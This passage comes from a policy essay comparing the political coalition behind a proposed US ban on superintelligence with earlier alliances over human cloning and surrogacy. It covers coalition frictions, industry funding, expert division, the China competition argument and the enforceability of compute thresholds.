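When the allies act separately, they bring in their other causes. Sanders's supporters could not accept Bannon's plan to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories, because it would judge scientists by nationality. The Sanders bill would create a cabinet department, a federal licensing system and prison terms for executives, which few Republicans would accept even if they feared superintelligence. A conservative version might rely on liability and export controls, but Bannon's side has not produced one.

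Sanders and Bannon are both hostile to the people who own the AI industry, a shared cause that the surrogacy alliances lacked. Feminists and bishops both disliked surrogacy brokers, but brokers were never a national political issue. Shared anger probably makes it easier for the two men to appear together, but it does little to settle what the law should say. It could also push away the industry's own dissenters, such as Scholz, whose warnings the campaign needs.

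The allies may also use each other's words, as Focus on the Family used those of women's health advocates in its Missouri brochure. The same could happen to Bengio or Russell. Their warnings appear in speeches for a permanent ban, although both have described the Statement as a way to proceed safely.

### Those who expect to benefit

The AI companies have more money than the supporters of research cloning had in 2002. At the assembly, Sanders challenged their chief executives to stop funding groups that campaign against candidates who want strict rules. The Future of Life Institute is also well funded compared with earlier campaigns. Hardin's announcement of the Declaration mentions an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, far more than Kristol's side spent on television against cloning.

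Experts are much more divided than they were over cloning. Five Nobel laureates and two of the founders of modern AI signed the Statement. In September the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, which the biotechnology lobby never did for its own research. The AI leaders' proposals still differ greatly from the bill. OpenAI has described gradually raising the permitted level of intelligence as safety methods improve, so it would keep the goal that Sanders wants to outlaw.

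No known patients' movement lobbies for superintelligence as one did for research cloning, and the campaigners have tried to prevent one from forming. Moore and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said they wanted AI tools that help cure diseases. Kristol's allies had made a similar promise about adult stem cells, but it did not satisfy patients who believed that cloning would cure them sooner. If a company could persuade people with cancer that only a superintelligent system would find a treatment in time, they would lobby senators.

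Legislators have also been reluctant to take away something that people already use, as California's exemption for fertility eggs showed. A ban on superintelligence would not take away a product anyone uses now, but the bill's pause would freeze systems that many businesses and users depend on. This is another reason the ban might pass more easily without the pause.

### Where the comparison fails

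Many politicians believe that restricting AI could lead to something like defeat in a war, which no government feared from refusing to clone people or allow surrogacy. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," said Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Supporters of research cloning also warned that scientists would go abroad, but they feared a commercial and scientific loss. The argument about rival countries is strongest among conservatives who care about national defence, whose votes Sanders would need for a two-thirds majority.

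The Sanders bill would tell the State Department to seek agreements to ban superintelligence and would use export controls against countries that might build it. Casar said some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause before such an agreement exists. Their concern is reasonable, since a pause by one country does not bind its rivals. But a government that refuses to stop its own companies has little to offer in negotiations, so a domestic pause with an early review date might help secure a treaty.

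Training an AI system with 10²⁵ operations would be easier to police than cloning embryos, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. This advantage may shrink as engineers find ways to build the same abilities with less computing, and adjusting the threshold each year would not help much if the smaller systems were also easier to conceal.

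Many of the allies against AI also share a fear that the surrogacy campaigns lacked, because superintelligence might harm everyone. Sanders and Moore can both fear it without agreeing on who counts as a person. But Bannon told the assembly "We're not doomers", and many unions care more about jobs. People who joined out of fear would also have good reason to leave if AI companies went several years without a serious accident, or if scientists found a reliable way to control advanced systems. Those who objected to replacing human beings would stay.

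A danger that crosses borders also makes bans in only some places less useful. The differences among American state laws on cloning have done no obvious harm, because a cloned child in Oregon would not endanger anyone in Michigan. If the signers are right about superintelligence, a company in any one country could endanger people everywhere, including in countries that had banned it.
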